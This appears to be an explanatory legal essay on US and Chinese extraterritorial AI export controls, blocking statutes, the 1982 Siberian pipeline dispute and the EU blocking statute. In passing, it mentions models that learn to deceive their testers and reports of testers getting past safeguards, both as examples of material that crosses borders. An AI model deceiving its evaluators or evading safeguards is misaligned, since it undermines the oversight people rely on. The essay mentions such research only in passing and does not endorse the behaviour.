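# US and Chinese extraterritorial AI controls and what they leave lawful in international safety collaboration

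## How one country's rules reach conduct in another

An extraterritorial control is a national rule that binds conduct, goods or people outside that state's territory. The United States and China both apply such rules to artificial intelligence. US export law still applies to advanced computer chips after they leave the country, and a US rule in force since 19 November 2026 covers remote access to them. China has its own export restrictions, and since April 2026 the State Council's Decree 835 has allowed its government to forbid people to comply with foreign measures it has identified as improper. This kind of law is called a blocking statute.

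People who work on AI safety run into these rules because their work crosses borders. Institutes from different countries may test a model together for dangerous capabilities, Chinese and American scientists may want to run joint experiments, and a lab in Singapore may want to work with developers in both countries. What they may lawfully do depends partly on when one state may make rules for what people do in another, a question courts and diplomats have long argued over.

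### The accepted grounds

Jurisdiction covers three powers: making rules (prescription), applying them to cases in court (adjudication), and making people obey them (enforcement). Enforcement stops at the border, so American police cannot arrest a chip smuggler in Shenzhen unless China agrees. Rule-making is less strictly limited by borders. The United States can write a rule about a server in Shenzhen, then enforce it at home by fining the seller's American subsidiary or cutting the seller off from American suppliers.

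The usual starting point is the *Lotus* case of 1927. A French ship and a Turkish ship collided on the high seas, killing Turkish nationals, and Turkey prosecuted a French officer when his ship reached Istanbul. The Permanent Court of International Justice, the forerunner of today's world court, upheld Turkey's right to do so. It reasoned that a state may not exercise its power on another's soil without permission, but has wide freedom to apply its law at home to events abroad. Practice since then has centred on the link between the state and the conduct. In 2006 the International Law Commission, the United Nations body that works to codify international law, surveyed the recognised links, four of which matter here.

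Territory is the plainest basis for a state's jurisdiction, and it also covers conduct that is only partly abroad, such as a fraud planned in one country and carried out in another. Nationality lets a state bind its citizens, companies, ships and aircraft wherever they are. Under the effects doctrine, a state may regulate conduct that takes place wholly abroad if it has a substantial effect at home, as when foreign producers fix the price of goods that Americans buy. The protective principle covers foreign acts that threaten a state's fundamental interests, above all national security.

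Territory and nationality are settled grounds for jurisdiction, but the other two have been more disputed. American courts developed the effects doctrine in antitrust cases from the 1940s on. Other countries objected strongly, but the European Union, Germany and South Korea have all since given their own competition laws extraterritorial reach, as the International Law Commission recorded.

### Six ways to reach abroad

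Most of the American techniques are in the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which govern "dual-use" goods, software and technology, meaning those with both civilian and military uses. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers them. An item that is "subject to the EAR" falls within BIS's jurisdiction, but whether it needs a licence depends on what it is, where it is going, who will use it and for what.

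The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 734* applies the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) to everything inside the United States and to every item of US origin, wherever it is. The EAR therefore also govern re-exports, which are shipments of controlled items from one foreign country to another. If a Malaysian distributor buys American chips and sends them on to Shanghai, American law governs the shipment to Shanghai as well as the original shipment to Malaysia.

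BIS applies the EAR to a foreign-made product when controlled US content exceeds a set share of the product's value, called the de minimis threshold. The threshold is usually 25 per cent, but it is 10 per cent for a few embargoed destinations such as Iran. If a German laboratory instrument worth €100,000 contains €20,000 of controlled American parts, the EAR would normally not cover its sale to Brazil but would cover its sale to Iran. For some goods the threshold is zero. Certain chipmaking machines bound for China come under the EAR if they contain a single American integrated circuit of a listed kind.

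The foreign direct product rule can apply to items with no American content. It covers items made abroad with specified US technology or software, or in a plant whose essential equipment is a product of such technology. Suppose a Taiwanese factory makes a Chinese-designed chip with no American parts, but tests every wafer on a machine derived from listed American technology. Testing equipment counts as essential, so the chip can be subject to the EAR. The rule has several versions, each covering different products and different destinations or customers. BIS aimed one version at the Chinese company Huawei and in 2022 extended the approach to other Chinese organisations in advanced computing, according to the Export Compliance Training Institute's *Understanding the Foreign Direct Product Rule*.

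Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.13 Export*, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States is a "deemed export", even if nothing is shipped. Boston College's *Key Definitions*, written for the university's researchers, lists demonstrations, oral briefings and site visits as ways this can happen, and explains that the EAR go by the person's most recent citizenship or permanent residency. So a professor in Boston who shows controlled source code to a visiting Chinese scientist has exported it to China. If a lab in Toronto shows that code to a Chinese employee, the Bureau's rules treat the release as a "deemed reexport".

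Some rules apply to people regardless of the goods involved. The EAR restrict what "US persons", who include citizens, permanent residents and companies, may do anywhere in the world to support nuclear, missile, chemical or biological weapons programmes and certain military-intelligence users. These restrictions cover an American engineer in Dubai who advises a foreign missile programme, even if every component and drawing is foreign.

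Secondary sanctions, the last of the six, lie outside the EAR. They penalise a foreigner for dealing with a sanctioned country or person, even when the deal involves no American party, goods or money. Under the Iran and Libya Sanctions Act of 1996, non-American oil companies that invested in Iranian fields could lose benefits such as US export licences and large loans from US banks. Strictly speaking, such a measure does not order the foreign company to do anything, but leaves it to choose between Iran and the American market. Defenders of these sanctions rely on that point, since every state may decide whom to trade with. The International Law Commission nevertheless cited this act, along with the Helms-Burton Act on Cuba, as a particularly controversial extension of extraterritorial jurisdiction.

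### Can a chip have a nationality?

Jurisdiction over the engineer in Dubai is easy to justify because nationality is an accepted ground. A product's origin is not on the Commission's list of grounds. International law gives companies, ships and aircraft a nationality, but not semiconductors, and a chip that has left California no longer has a territorial link to the United States.

American officials can defend the practice by arguing that the buyer consented, since he knew the conditions when he bought and often signed an undertaking to respect them. They can also invoke the protective principle, on the grounds that an advanced chip may end up in a weapon. Consent is a decent argument against the Malaysian distributor, but it weakens with every resale and has little force against a customer who signed nothing and whose chip was never American. The protective principle applies to more cases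 but is hard to limit, because if it covers any product that might someday add to a rival's strength, it covers most of modern industry.

*Part 734* does not settle the dispute over jurisdiction, because it states how far the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has exercised its legal authority, not the limits of that authority. One provision shows how the dispute can end. BIS sets a zero threshold for US content in certain lithography machines, which print circuit patterns on chips, when they are destined for advanced chip production. That threshold does not apply if the country that first exported the machine controls such machines itself, since the United States then has much less need to assert jurisdiction. Japan added this equipment to its control list in July 2023, and the Netherlands did so in September 2024.

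### Double prohibitions and contradictory commands

Two states can regulate the same act without forcing anyone to break one state's law to obey the other's. Suppose the United States and China both forbid a company to give a foreign tester a copy of its model. The company can obey both laws by withholding the copy, though this double prohibition can end a research project.

American and Chinese rules can also contradict each other. Suppose the United States forbids a Singaporean supplier to sell to a Chinese laboratory, and China forbids the supplier to comply with that ban. The supplier must then break one of the two laws. Obeying the American rule does not excuse it from the Chinese one, because under *Part 734* compliance with the EAR does not relieve anyone of duties under foreign law.

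Many cases fall in between, with one state forbidding what the other merely allows or encourages. The leading American decision on whether that counts as a conflict is *Hartford Fire Insurance Co. v. California* (1993). Nineteen state attorneys general and some private plaintiffs had sued American insurers and a group of London reinsurers, the firms that insure insurers. They alleged that the London firms had agreed among themselves to offer American companies cover only on restricted terms, with less protection against pollution claims. The London firms did not deny that this had direct and substantial effects in the United States, but argued that they had acted lawfully in England, under a system of regulation and self-regulation that Parliament had approved.

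Lower courts had been deciding such cases by weighing the two countries' interests. In this one, the trial judge and the court of appeals both found a conflict with English law, weighed it, and reached opposite results. Justice Souter, writing for a five-to-four majority of the Supreme Court, asked only whether there was a "true conflict". He found none, because English law did not require the London firms to make their agreement, so they could have obeyed both countries by not making it. Justice Scalia, dissenting, called this a "breathtakingly broad proposition" that would bring American law into conflict with the legitimate interests of close trading partners.

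In *Conflict, Balancing of Interests, and the Exercise of Jurisdiction to Prescribe*, Lowenfeld (1995) argued that the majority had misread the Restatement, an influential summary of US foreign relations law that both sides quoted. He was not a neutral reader, having worked on both the Restatement and the London firms' case, but his point about the text is a good one. The passage that Souter used covers only when one of two states with equally reasonable claims must consider giving way. If one country requires a company to keep its books on a cash basis and another requires an accrual basis, the company can keep two sets and neither state need yield. That does not mean the two states have no conflict. For Lowenfeld, conflict is also about "interests, values and competing priorities", and he pointed to cases that Souter's test handles badly, such as an agreement that a British minister had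 reviewed and approved but not ordered. *The Supreme Court and International Law*, a comment printed directly after his, argued that the Court had got the law right.

The narrow test has lasted in antitrust enforcement. In guidelines of 2017 the US Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission wrote that no conflict of law exists if a person can comply with both sovereigns, or if the foreign law is neutral, though they still give some weight to a foreign government's stated policies when deciding whether to bring a case. If an American court took the same approach to AI, it would see no true conflict where Beijing merely encouraged a joint safety project that Washington forbade. (The court might have even less room than in *Hartford Fire*. The antitrust statute there left its foreign reach to the judges, whereas the EAR spell theirs out.)

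A Chinese order might excuse a person from breaking US law under the defence of foreign compulsion, which can apply when another state forced the person to act. The Department of Justice and the Commission accept the defence on three conditions. The foreign government must have compelled the conduct on pain of penal or other severe sanctions, the person must be able to carry it out entirely on that government's territory, and the government must have acted as a government, not as a trader. In their example, producers in three countries all cut output of a commodity. Two of the governments urged the cuts, and the third ordered them, with substantial penalties for refusal, so only producers in the third country have the defence.

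Foreign state compulsion is a narrow defence. According to the Transnational Litigation Blog's *A Primer on Foreign State Compulsion*, it developed mostly around antitrust and American demands for documents, and international law does not generally oblige states to offer it. The person invoking it must usually also have tried in good faith to avoid the conflict. When the Department of Justice or the Commission demands documents, neither treats the "mere existence" of a blocking statute as a conflict. A company would have to show that the foreign state really intends to punish it, so an actual order with a penalty attached would help far more in an American court than a statute nobody has enforced.

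### What crosses the border

These rules apply to the specific things that collaborators send across a border, not to collaboration as a whole. A single safety project can send eight different things, and different law applies to each.

| What crosses | Example | Rules it is likely to meet |
|---|---|---|
| Model access | A tester in London sends prompts to a model running in California | Rules on remote services and on dealings with listed parties |
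| Weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) | A developer gives a foreign institute a full copy | Export and re-export controls |
| Computing power | A Chinese team rents American chips in a Malaysian data centre | Chip controls, including the November 2026 rule |
| Test questions | One institute sends another its questions about making pathogens | Technology controls and secrecy law |
| Results | A report explains how testers got past a safeguard | Technology controls, secrecy law and publication exclusions |
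| Personal data | Testers share logs of real users' conversations | Privacy and data-export law |
| People | A Chinese researcher spends six months at an American lab | Deemed-export and visa rules |
| Money | A foundation pays a foreign lab's salaries | Sanctions and investment rules |

The categories leak into one another. The visiting researcher brings no goods, but what colleagues show him on a screen may count as technology.

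Under *Part 734*, the EAR do not cover technology and software published without restriction, or the results of fundamental research that the researchers intend, and are free, to publish. An ordinary paper on how models learn to deceive their testers easily qualifies. A bank of test questions may not, because evaluators often keep their questions private so that developers cannot train models on the answers. A private set of questions cannot use the exclusion for published work, though whether it counts as controlled technology depends on its content. The exclusion for fundamental research covers only a project's results. In a note to the rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security specifies that the exclusion does not extend to controlled technology or software released to enable the research. Two teams may therefore be free to publish everything they learn from a model but still need a licence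 before one gives the other the controlled technology or software needed to study it.

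## The Siberian gas pipeline dispute of 1982

Dresser France, a French company, had contracted to supply compressors for a Soviet gas pipeline. In August 1982 France ordered it to deliver them, and the United States forbade it to. The company built the compressors in France, but it belonged to Dresser Industries of Dallas and used technology licensed from that parent.

### From American exports to European factories

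The pipeline was to run about 3,500 miles from northern Siberia to Western Europe. Perlow (1983) recounts in *Taking Peacetime Trade Sanctions to the Limit* that the Reagan administration had disliked the project from the start, partly because gas sales would earn Moscow hard currency and partly because Europe might come to depend on the gas. On 13 December 1981, Poland's government imposed martial law and imprisoned officials of the Solidarity trade union. President Reagan held the Soviet Union responsible and, at the end of the month, banned selling it American equipment and technology for transmitting and refining oil and gas.

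The ban mainly stopped General Electric from shipping rotors, a key part of the turbines that drive a pipeline's compressors. European firms were building those turbines under licence from General Electric. But John Brown Engineering in Scotland and Nuovo Pignone in Italy already had some rotors in stock, and Alsthom-Atlantique in France held a licence to make its own.

On 18 June 1982 Reagan extended the controls to close these gaps. A foreign subsidiary of an American company now needed US permission to sell oil and gas equipment to the Soviet Union, even if the equipment contained nothing American. Any foreign company needed permission to re-export such equipment if it came from the United States. A foreign licensee needed permission for products made with American technology, no matter when the technology had left the United States, as long as the licence or royalty arrangement was in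 place. This last provision was an early and very broad foreign direct product rule.

The Commerce Department expected the June rules to affect about 13 licensees and seven subsidiaries. The rules applied even to contracts signed before any pipeline sanctions existed. AEG-Kanis, part of an ailing West German group, stood to lose an order for 47 turbines worth 650 million marks, which threatened more than a thousand jobs.

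### The European protest

The European Community, the forerunner of the European Union, formally protested on 12 August. In *Comments on the U.S. Regulations Concerning Trade with the U.S.S.R* (1982), it argued that territory could not justify the rules because the conduct was in Europe. Nationality could not justify them either, it argued, because in the *Barcelona Traction* case of 1970 the International Court of Justice had determined a company's nationality chiefly by where it is incorporated and has its registered office, not by who owns it. The Community also rejected the idea that jurisdiction could follow a product abroad, because "goods and technology do not have any nationality".

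The American claim over licensees had some basis in consent. Since the early 1950s, according to the Congressional Research Service (1982), any sale or licence of US technology abroad had required a clause in which the buyer agreed to respect American rules on resale. The Community called the systematic use of such clauses a misuse of freedom of contract, and said that no company could sign away its own government's right to object. Dresser argued more narrowly in the American courts that the United States had never before tried to control the products of previously exported technology unless the recipient had agreed to obey later controls (Appleton 1984, *Dresser Industries*).

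The Community also pointed out that the US export statute had separate sections for national security and foreign policy controls, and that Reagan had used the second, which made it hard for his lawyers to invoke the protective principle. This was a strong argument against the 1982 rules, but it would have little force against a government that cited national security from the start. The Community argued that the effects doctrine did not justify the rules either, because a sale from Europe to the Soviet Union had no direct and substantial effect inside the United States.

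The protest's next argument was based on American law. Congress had passed legislation to keep US companies out of other countries' boycotts, so it could hardly expect Europeans to accept being forced into an American one.

In a press notice issued the same day, the European Community (1982) questioned whether the measures would work at all. The Soviet Union could finish the line with its own technology, it argued, and the embargo gave Moscow a strong reason to develop its own turbines and compressors. There was a precedent. In the Kennedy years the United States had pressed West Germany to cancel sales of wide-diameter pipe, and the Soviet ambassador later thanked an American official, George Ball, for forcing his country to build its own pipe mills. (The story is Ball's own, and Perlow repeats it.)

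### Britain's blocking statute

Britain already had a law for such cases, the *Protection of Trading Interests Act 1980*, which grew out of antitrust disputes. American action against shipping companies had led to a narrower British statute in 1964, as Voetelink (2022) notes in *Limits on the Extraterritoriality of United States Export Control and Sanctions Legislation*, and the uranium litigation of the 1970s persuaded ministers to go further.

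Westinghouse, an American builder of nuclear reactors, had promised its customers uranium at fixed prices and could not afford to deliver when the market price rose several times over. The customers sued. In 1976 Westinghouse sued 29 uranium producers in an Illinois court, alleging that an international cartel had driven up the price. It claimed treble damages, which American antitrust law awards to successful plaintiffs. It also asked the English courts to obtain documents and testimony from the British mining company Rio Tinto-Zinc. The House of Lords refused, after the British Attorney General had argued that the American investigation infringed British sovereignty. Nine of the foreign producers never appeared in the Illinois court, which entered default judgments against them.

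The 1980 Act addressed each part of that experience. It lets a minister forbid people in Britain to hand over commercial documents to foreign courts and authorities, and it bars British courts from enforcing foreign judgments for multiple damages. Its "clawback" lets a British defendant who has paid such damages sue in Britain to recover the part that exceeds compensation. If an American court trebles a $10 million loss to $30 million, for example, the defendant can recover $20 million. The defendant can bring that claim even against someone outside the British courts' normal jurisdiction, so the Act itself has some extraterritorial reach. The clawback is not available to a company whose principal place of business was in the foreign country, or where the case concerned only business carried on there.

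Section 1 contained the power that mattered for the pipeline. It covers foreign measures "for regulating or controlling international trade", which extends well beyond antitrust. The minister must first make an order identifying a measure that threatens British trading interests by controlling conduct outside the foreign state's territory. He can then direct businesses in Britain not to comply with it. Anyone who knowingly disobeys a direction commits an offence and faces a fine, which is unlimited in the higher courts.

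The British government made its order against the American rules on 30 June 1982. Peter Rees, the trade minister, defended it in the House of Commons on 19 July (Hansard, 1982). Asked how Washington could demand European sanctions while selling the Soviet Union vast amounts of grain, Rees replied that he had raised this "anomaly" with the US Commerce Secretary, Malcolm Baldrige, and had not been entirely persuaded by the explanation. He added that Britain would not hesitate to use its further powers. On 2 August the government directed four companies, including John Brown, not to comply with the embargo.

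A direction legally required John Brown to deliver, or at least not to refuse on American grounds, but did not protect it from American retaliation. The clawback applies only to money paid under a judgment for multiple damages, and the Act offers no compensation to a company that loses its American suppliers because it obeyed a British minister.

### Dresser France delivers

France went further than forbidding compliance when, on 23 August, it formally requisitioned Dresser France's services and ordered the company to complete and deliver the compressors. The prime minister's office had announced on 22 July that French companies must honour their pipeline contracts. Opposition politicians in Paris suggested that the requisition order might be illegal, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *US readies pipeline penalties* (1982). On the day of the requisition, Dresser Industries and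 its French subsidiary sued in Washington to prevent American sanctions.

Three of the 21 compressors left France on 26 August aboard a Soviet ship that French police had watched over during loading. Two hours after it sailed, the Commerce Department applied for an order denying Dresser France its export privileges, which it obtained that day. The order revoked the company's US export licences and barred it from any transaction involving goods or technical data exported from the United States.

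Other companies delivered too, and the department issued similar orders against them:

| Company | Country | Order | Equipment delivered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creusot-Loire | France | August | Prime contractor for the Dresser compressors |
| Nuovo Pignone | Italy | 4 September | Two turbines with General Electric rotors |
| John Brown | Britain | 9 September | Six turbines with General Electric rotors |
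| AEG-Kanis and Mannesmann | West Germany | 5 October | Two turbines with rotors made under General Electric licence |

Dresser pleaded foreign compulsion because France had ordered the shipment. In Appleton's account, the US government replied that Dresser France had not tried to get out of the order and had encouraged the French government to issue it. This shows a practical difficulty with blocking orders, since a company caught between two states has good reason to ask its host government for protection, but asking may weaken its defence in the other country's courts. The judges in Washington refused to suspend the sanctions while the case continued, and the dispute ended before they had to settle the larger questions.

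### The Sensor judgment

A Dutch court did address the question of jurisdiction in *Compagnie Européenne des Pétroles SA v. Sensor Nederland BV*, decided at The Hague on 17 September 1982. A French buyer had ordered geophones, which detect ground vibrations in oil and gas prospecting, for delivery to the Soviet Union. The seller, Sensor, was a Dutch company with an American parent. It refused to deliver, citing the US embargo.

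The court found that Dutch law governed the contract. But Dutch judges can sometimes give effect to another country's mandatory rules, so the court also examined whether international law allowed the United States to impose the embargo on Sensor.

Sensor had been formed under Dutch law and had its seat in the Netherlands, and a treaty between the Netherlands and the United States, in force since 1957, tied a company's nationality to the law under which it was formed. Sensor was therefore Dutch despite its American ownership, and the court held that the US claim to jurisdiction "would not appear to be justified by the nationality principle" (quoted in Voetelink). The court did not think the embargo's foreign policy aims brought it under the protective principle. It also could not see how a non-American company's export of non-American goods to Russia would have direct and unlawful effects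 within the United States. Since the contract had too little connection with the United States for a Dutch judge to apply American law to it, the court ordered Sensor to deliver.

The Sensor judgment came from a court of first instance in summary proceedings, and it addressed the American claim in its weakest form. The geophones were not of American origin, so the case depended on Sensor's ownership. In a case about an American rotor, or a turbine built from General Electric's designs, a court would have had to decide whether the product itself could give the United States jurisdiction. The judgment also did not stop the sanctions, since the orders against the two West German companies came more than two weeks later.

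### What Washington got in return

American officials signalled that they would drop the controls if the Europeans agreed to a tighter policy on trade and credit with the Eastern bloc. After talks among the allies, Reagan announced on 13 November that he was lifting the sanctions. He described a "substantial agreement" under which the allies would curb credits to the Soviet Union and sign no new contracts for Soviet gas while they studied alternatives. The Commerce Department removed the December and June rules. Companies could again export compressors and turbines without individual licences, though the department kept controls on manufacturing equipment and new technology.

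About three hours later, the French Foreign Ministry announced that France was "not a party" to any such deal. Perlow attributes this to the way Reagan had presented the bargain. France had always maintained that the sanctions were illegal and that the United States must withdraw them unconditionally, whereas Reagan needed to show that he had received something in return for lifting them. Perlow writes that the White House was furious because France had seemed to endorse the accord all week.

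The agreement, whatever its exact status, did not stop the pipeline. The promise to sign no new gas contracts did not affect existing ones, and the supply of compressors and turbines could now go ahead.

### What ended the controls

Reagan said the pressure had worked because the allies had agreed to a common line on credit and energy that they had previously resisted. Appleton calls the controls an overwhelming failure, judged by their declared aim of keeping pipeline equipment from the Soviet Union. Perlow argues that diplomacy was the only effective way out of a deadlock that was hurting the United States politically and economically, and Voetelink also credits a diplomatic settlement. None of these accounts gives the blocking orders the main credit.

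The sequence of events mostly supports Perlow. Italian and West German companies delivered, although Perlow records no legal order from either government, only a formal announcement from Italy and objections from West Germany. The West German companies did so after seeing what had happened to Dresser France and John Brown. If blocking orders had been decisive, companies in both countries would probably have obeyed Washington. They had large contracts to protect and their governments' political support, which seems to have been enough.

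The orders probably mattered more for the two companies with American parents. A subsidiary normally does what its parent tells it, and American prosecutors could easily pursue Dresser Industries. The French requisition gave Dresser Industries a reason to let the shipment go. Sensor, which had no such order from its own government, refused to deliver until a court ordered it to.

Baldrige estimated that the denial orders would cost Dresser France, Creusot-Loire, John Brown and Nuovo Pignone between $75 million and $600 million each in lost sales over three years, and that American companies would also lose about $600 million. The administration had already narrowed the orders in early September, twelve days after the first one, to cover only oil and gas equipment and technology. Perlow attributes this to officials' fear that a total ban would badly damage John Brown, which was already in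 financial trouble, and embarrass Margaret Thatcher, one of Reagan's most valued allies.

The Europeans got the June rules withdrawn but did not win the legal argument behind their protest. US export law kept its pre-1982 extraterritorial provisions, and the Europeans were still objecting to them in April 1983. The Community had no blocking statute of its own until 1996. Voetelink nevertheless finds that export controls caused no further major dispute with allies. He suggests that foreign buyers have generally accepted American conditions by signing contracts and end-use forms, although he concedes that customers who depend on American suppliers may have little choice. The Community had condemned much the same contract clauses in 1982 as a way around international law.

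## The EU blocking statute, from Cuba in 1996 to Iran in 2018

Fourteen years after the pipeline dispute, the United States passed two laws that penalised foreign companies for doing business in Cuba, Iran and Libya. The European Community answered in November 1996 with a blocking statute, which is still in force. It binds companies directly, without the ministerial order that the British act of 1980 requires.

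### Two American laws of 1996

In February 1996 the Cuban air force shot down two private planes flown by Cuban exiles from Florida, killing four people. Congress responded within weeks with the Helms-Burton Act, which added to the US embargo on Cuba. Title III let Americans, including Cubans who became US citizens after the confiscation, sue anyone who "trafficked" in property that the Cuban government had confiscated from them. Trafficking included using, selling or managing the property.

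If a Spanish hotel chain ran a resort on land that the Cuban government took in 1960 from a family now living in Miami, the family could sue the chain in Florida for the land's value. In some cases they could sue for three times that value, even though the chain had never dealt with them. Title IV also barred people who trafficked in confiscated property from the United States, along with their spouses and minor children.

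The president could suspend the right to sue for six months at a time. President Clinton did so in July 1996, before anyone could file a case.

The Iran and Libya Sanctions Act followed in August 1996. It penalized foreign oil companies that invested more than a set amount in Iran, later $20 million in a 12-month period.

### What the regulation requires

The Council of the European Union adopted the blocking statute, *Council Regulation (EC) No 2271/96*, in 1996. It applies to companies incorporated in the EU, including the European subsidiaries of American groups, and to most people living or working there. It counters only the foreign laws listed in its annex, all American measures on Cuba or Iran. The Export Administration Regulations are not on the list, so a Dutch company that follows American chip controls does not breach the statute. Since 2014 the European Commission, the EU's executive,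 has been able to add laws itself, subject to a veto by the European Parliament or the member states.

Under Article 2, anyone whose economic interests suffer because of a listed law must tell the Commission within 30 days. In a company, this duty falls on the directors and managers. Under Article 4, foreign judgments and official decisions based on a listed law have no effect in the EU. If the Miami family won in Florida, it could not collect from the hotel chain's Spanish bank account.

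Article 5 bans anyone covered by the statute from complying with a listed law, directly or through a subsidiary, "actively or by deliberate omission". A company that would suffer serious damage by defying the American law can ask the Commission for authorisation to obey it. Under the Commission's guidance, the ban still applies while the request is pending (Schmidt 2026, *Hintergrund, aktuelle Rechtsprechung und aktuelle rechtspolitische Entwicklungen im Bereich der Sanktionsabwehr*). During that time, the company risks American penalties for defying the American law and European penalties for obeying it.

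Article 6 contains the clawback, which goes further than the British one by covering all damages caused by a listed law, plus legal costs. The injured company can sue whoever caused the loss and have a court seize that person's assets in Europe. This could work against a plaintiff in Miami who owns property in Spain. It offers little when the loss comes from a US government sanction, because states are generally immune from foreign lawsuits over their sovereign acts.

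The regulation leaves penalties to the member states. Germany allows fines of up to €500,000, and some other countries provide for prison sentences.

### The truce of 1997 and 1998

The Community also put pressure on the United States by asking the World Trade Organization (WTO) in October 1996 for a panel to rule on Helms-Burton. American officials maintained that the act was a matter of national security and outside the WTO's authority. A ruling was risky for both sides, because any government could use that argument to excuse a trade barrier if the panel accepted it, and Congress might turn against the WTO if the panel rejected it.

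On 11 April 1997 the two sides reached an understanding. The Community suspended its case. The Clinton administration said it expected to keep suspending Title III for the rest of the president's term, provided that Europe continued its efforts to promote democracy in Cuba. It also agreed to ask Congress for the power to waive Title IV. The panel stopped work, and its authority lapsed a year later. According to Schmidt, the blocking statute was hardly used.

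In 1997 the French oil company Total and partners from Russia and Malaysia signed a $2 billion contract to develop part of Iran's South Pars gas field, which exposed them to US sanctions under the Iran law. At a summit in London on 18 May 1998, the United States waived sanctions on all three companies and indicated that it would treat similar European investments the same way. In return, the EU agreed to withhold public loans and insurance from investments in illegally expropriated property, but only once Congress had allowed the president to waive Title IV, which it never did.

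Presidents of both parties upheld the main point of the truce for more than twenty years by renewing the suspension of Title III. In April 2019 the Trump administration announced that it would let the suspension lapse, and from 2 May Americans could sue. The EU protested that this broke the commitments of 1997 and 1998 and warned of a new WTO case and clawback claims in European courts, but the lawsuits went ahead.

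The settlement was fragile from the start because the 1997 promise covered only one president's term and Congress had not changed the act. Europe had given up a pending case in exchange for an exemption that any later president could end by doing nothing. The exemption's dependence on the president was clear again in January 2025, when President Biden notified Congress of a new suspension in his last week in office and his successor's administration withdrew the notice that same month.

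### Iran in 2018

The statute's second test involved the Iran nuclear agreement of 2015, under which Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. President Trump withdrew the United States from the agreement in May 2018 and restored American sanctions, again including secondary sanctions, in two stages that August and November.

The Commission adopted an updated annex on 6 June, adding the US laws on Iran passed since 1996. The Parliament and the member states had two months to object and did not, so the update took effect on 7 August, as the first American sanctions returned (EUbusiness, *Updated Blocking Statute in support of Iran nuclear deal*, 2018). From that day, a European company that left Iran because of those sanctions was breaking EU law.

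Many European companies left Iran anyway. Total had signed a new contract for South Pars in 2017. In May 2018 it said that American banks took part in more than 90 per cent of its financing and that it had over $10 billion of assets in the United States. It had so far spent less than €40 million on the Iranian project. Total asked for a waiver like the one it had received in 1998, failed to get one, and withdrew. The carmakers Renault, Peugeot and Daimler also pulled back. The legal scholar Markus Lieberknecht describes many European businesses "quietly" backing out of contracts that had become liabilities.

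France, Germany and Britain then tried to make trade possible without exposing banks to American penalties. In January 2019 they set up INSTEX (the Instrument in Support of Trade Exchanges), a company in Paris meant to match payments so that no money had to cross the Iranian border. Suppose a German firm sells €1 million of medicine to a hospital in Tehran, and an Italian firm buys €1 million of pistachios from an Iranian grower. INSTEX would have the Italian buyer pay the German seller, and a partner body in Iran would have the hospital pay the grower.

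INSTEX completed one transaction, a delivery of medical goods in March 2020. Its shareholders, by then ten European governments, decided to close it in March 2023 and blamed Iran for blocking further deals. Iran had wanted a channel for oil sales, but INSTEX concentrated on food and medicine, which American law already largely exempted from sanctions. Even for those goods, it needed companies willing to be seen trading with Iran, and it could not protect them if the US government objected.

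### Bank Melli's telephone lines

The leading case on the statute concerns telephone and internet contracts between Telekom Deutschland and the Hamburg branch of Bank Melli Iran, an Iranian state bank. In November 2018, about a week after the second round of American sanctions, Telekom ended the contracts with immediate effect, and later gave ordinary notice as well. It had no authorisation from the Commission and gave no reasons in its notices.

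Telekom may have had a commercial motive, since the bank had lost access to the SWIFT payment network and might soon have been unable to pay its bills. But Telekom's parent group earned about half its turnover in the United States, and its American subsidiary was seeking approval to merge with its rival Sprint. The US ambassador in Berlin thanked Deutsche Telekom on Twitter.

The bank sued. Under German law, a legal act that breaches a statutory prohibition is normally void, so if Telekom had breached Article 5, its notices had no effect and the contracts continued. The Hamburg regional court ordered Telekom to provide its services until the ordinary notice period ran out, but found ordinary notice lawful. The bank appealed, and the appeal court asked the EU's highest court how to interpret Article 5.

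The Court of Justice of the European Union answered on 21 December 2021, in a ruling it summarised in *The prohibition imposed by EU law on complying with secondary sanctions* (2021). It held first that the ban on complying with secondary sanctions applies even if no American authority has ordered the company to comply. Secondary sanctions work mainly by threat, so a ban that required an order would rarely apply.

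The court also ruled on the burden of proof. A company may end a contract with a sanctioned customer without giving reasons. German law would have required the bank to prove that Telekom was complying with US law, although the evidence was in Telekom's files. The court considered that this would undermine the ban, so if the circumstances suggest at first sight that a company was complying with a listed law, the company must prove that it had another motive.

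The judges made the statute easier to enforce but also set a limit. Because the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects the freedom to conduct a business, a national court may not revive a contract if that would cause disproportionate loss to the company that ended it. The Hamburg court had to weigh the statute's aims against the likelihood and size of the losses Telekom might suffer by keeping the bank as a customer. It could also consider that Telekom had apparently never asked the Commission for authorisation.

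This test makes the statute weakest against the companies most exposed to American pressure. A firm with half its business in the United States can plead a large loss. The firms that cannot, because they have no American business, had little reason to obey Washington in the first place. Applying for authorisation also helps a company. In February 2023 the Frankfurt appeal court considered the case of Clearstream, a German securities depository that had frozen the securities of a customer affected by the Iran sanctions and had applied to the Commission for authorisation. The judges held that enforcing the ban while the application was pending would be disproportionate, unless the interest in enforcement clearly outweighed the threatened losses. Schmidt defends this as consistent with the Luxembourg ruling, but it effectively suspends the ban for any company that files a plausible request.

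The Hamburg appeal court gave its own judgment on 14 October 2022 and allowed no further appeal. It examined Telekom's motive and held that it did not matter whether the American law applied to the transaction, only whether the person acting believed that it did. Schmidt agrees with critics that this test punishes a state of mind and extends the European ban further than the American rules it is supposed to counter. A Frankfurt court has since followed the Hamburg test.

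Gerard Hogan, the Advocate General who advised the EU Court of Justice, had largely supported the broad reading of the ban, but wrote, "It gives me no particular pleasure to arrive at this particular result" (quoted in Lieberknecht).

### How often the statute is enforced

Public enforcement has been rare. Schmidt, relying on a 2020 article, reports that Germany had imposed no fines. The law firm Sidley wrote in *EU Blocking Statute* (2022) that the statute had had "limited efficacy" until then. Al-Haq (2025), a Palestinian human rights organisation that wants the EU to use the statute more, found that member states had applied it little and in different ways.

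Austria did act once under the statute, in 2007, when it opened proceedings against the bank BAWAG for closing the accounts of about a hundred Cuban customers before its sale to an American investment fund. BAWAG took the customers back only after obtaining an exemption from the US authorities, and Austria dropped the case.

Private lawsuits have achieved more, particularly since the ruling on proof. On 27 June 2025 the Frankfurt appeal court awarded compensation to a German of Iranian descent whose bank of more than three decades had closed his accounts in 2020, soon after the US Treasury put him on its sanctions list. According to Tehran Bureau's *German court rebukes bank over U.S. sanctions compliance*, the judges inferred the breach from how soon the closures followed the listing.

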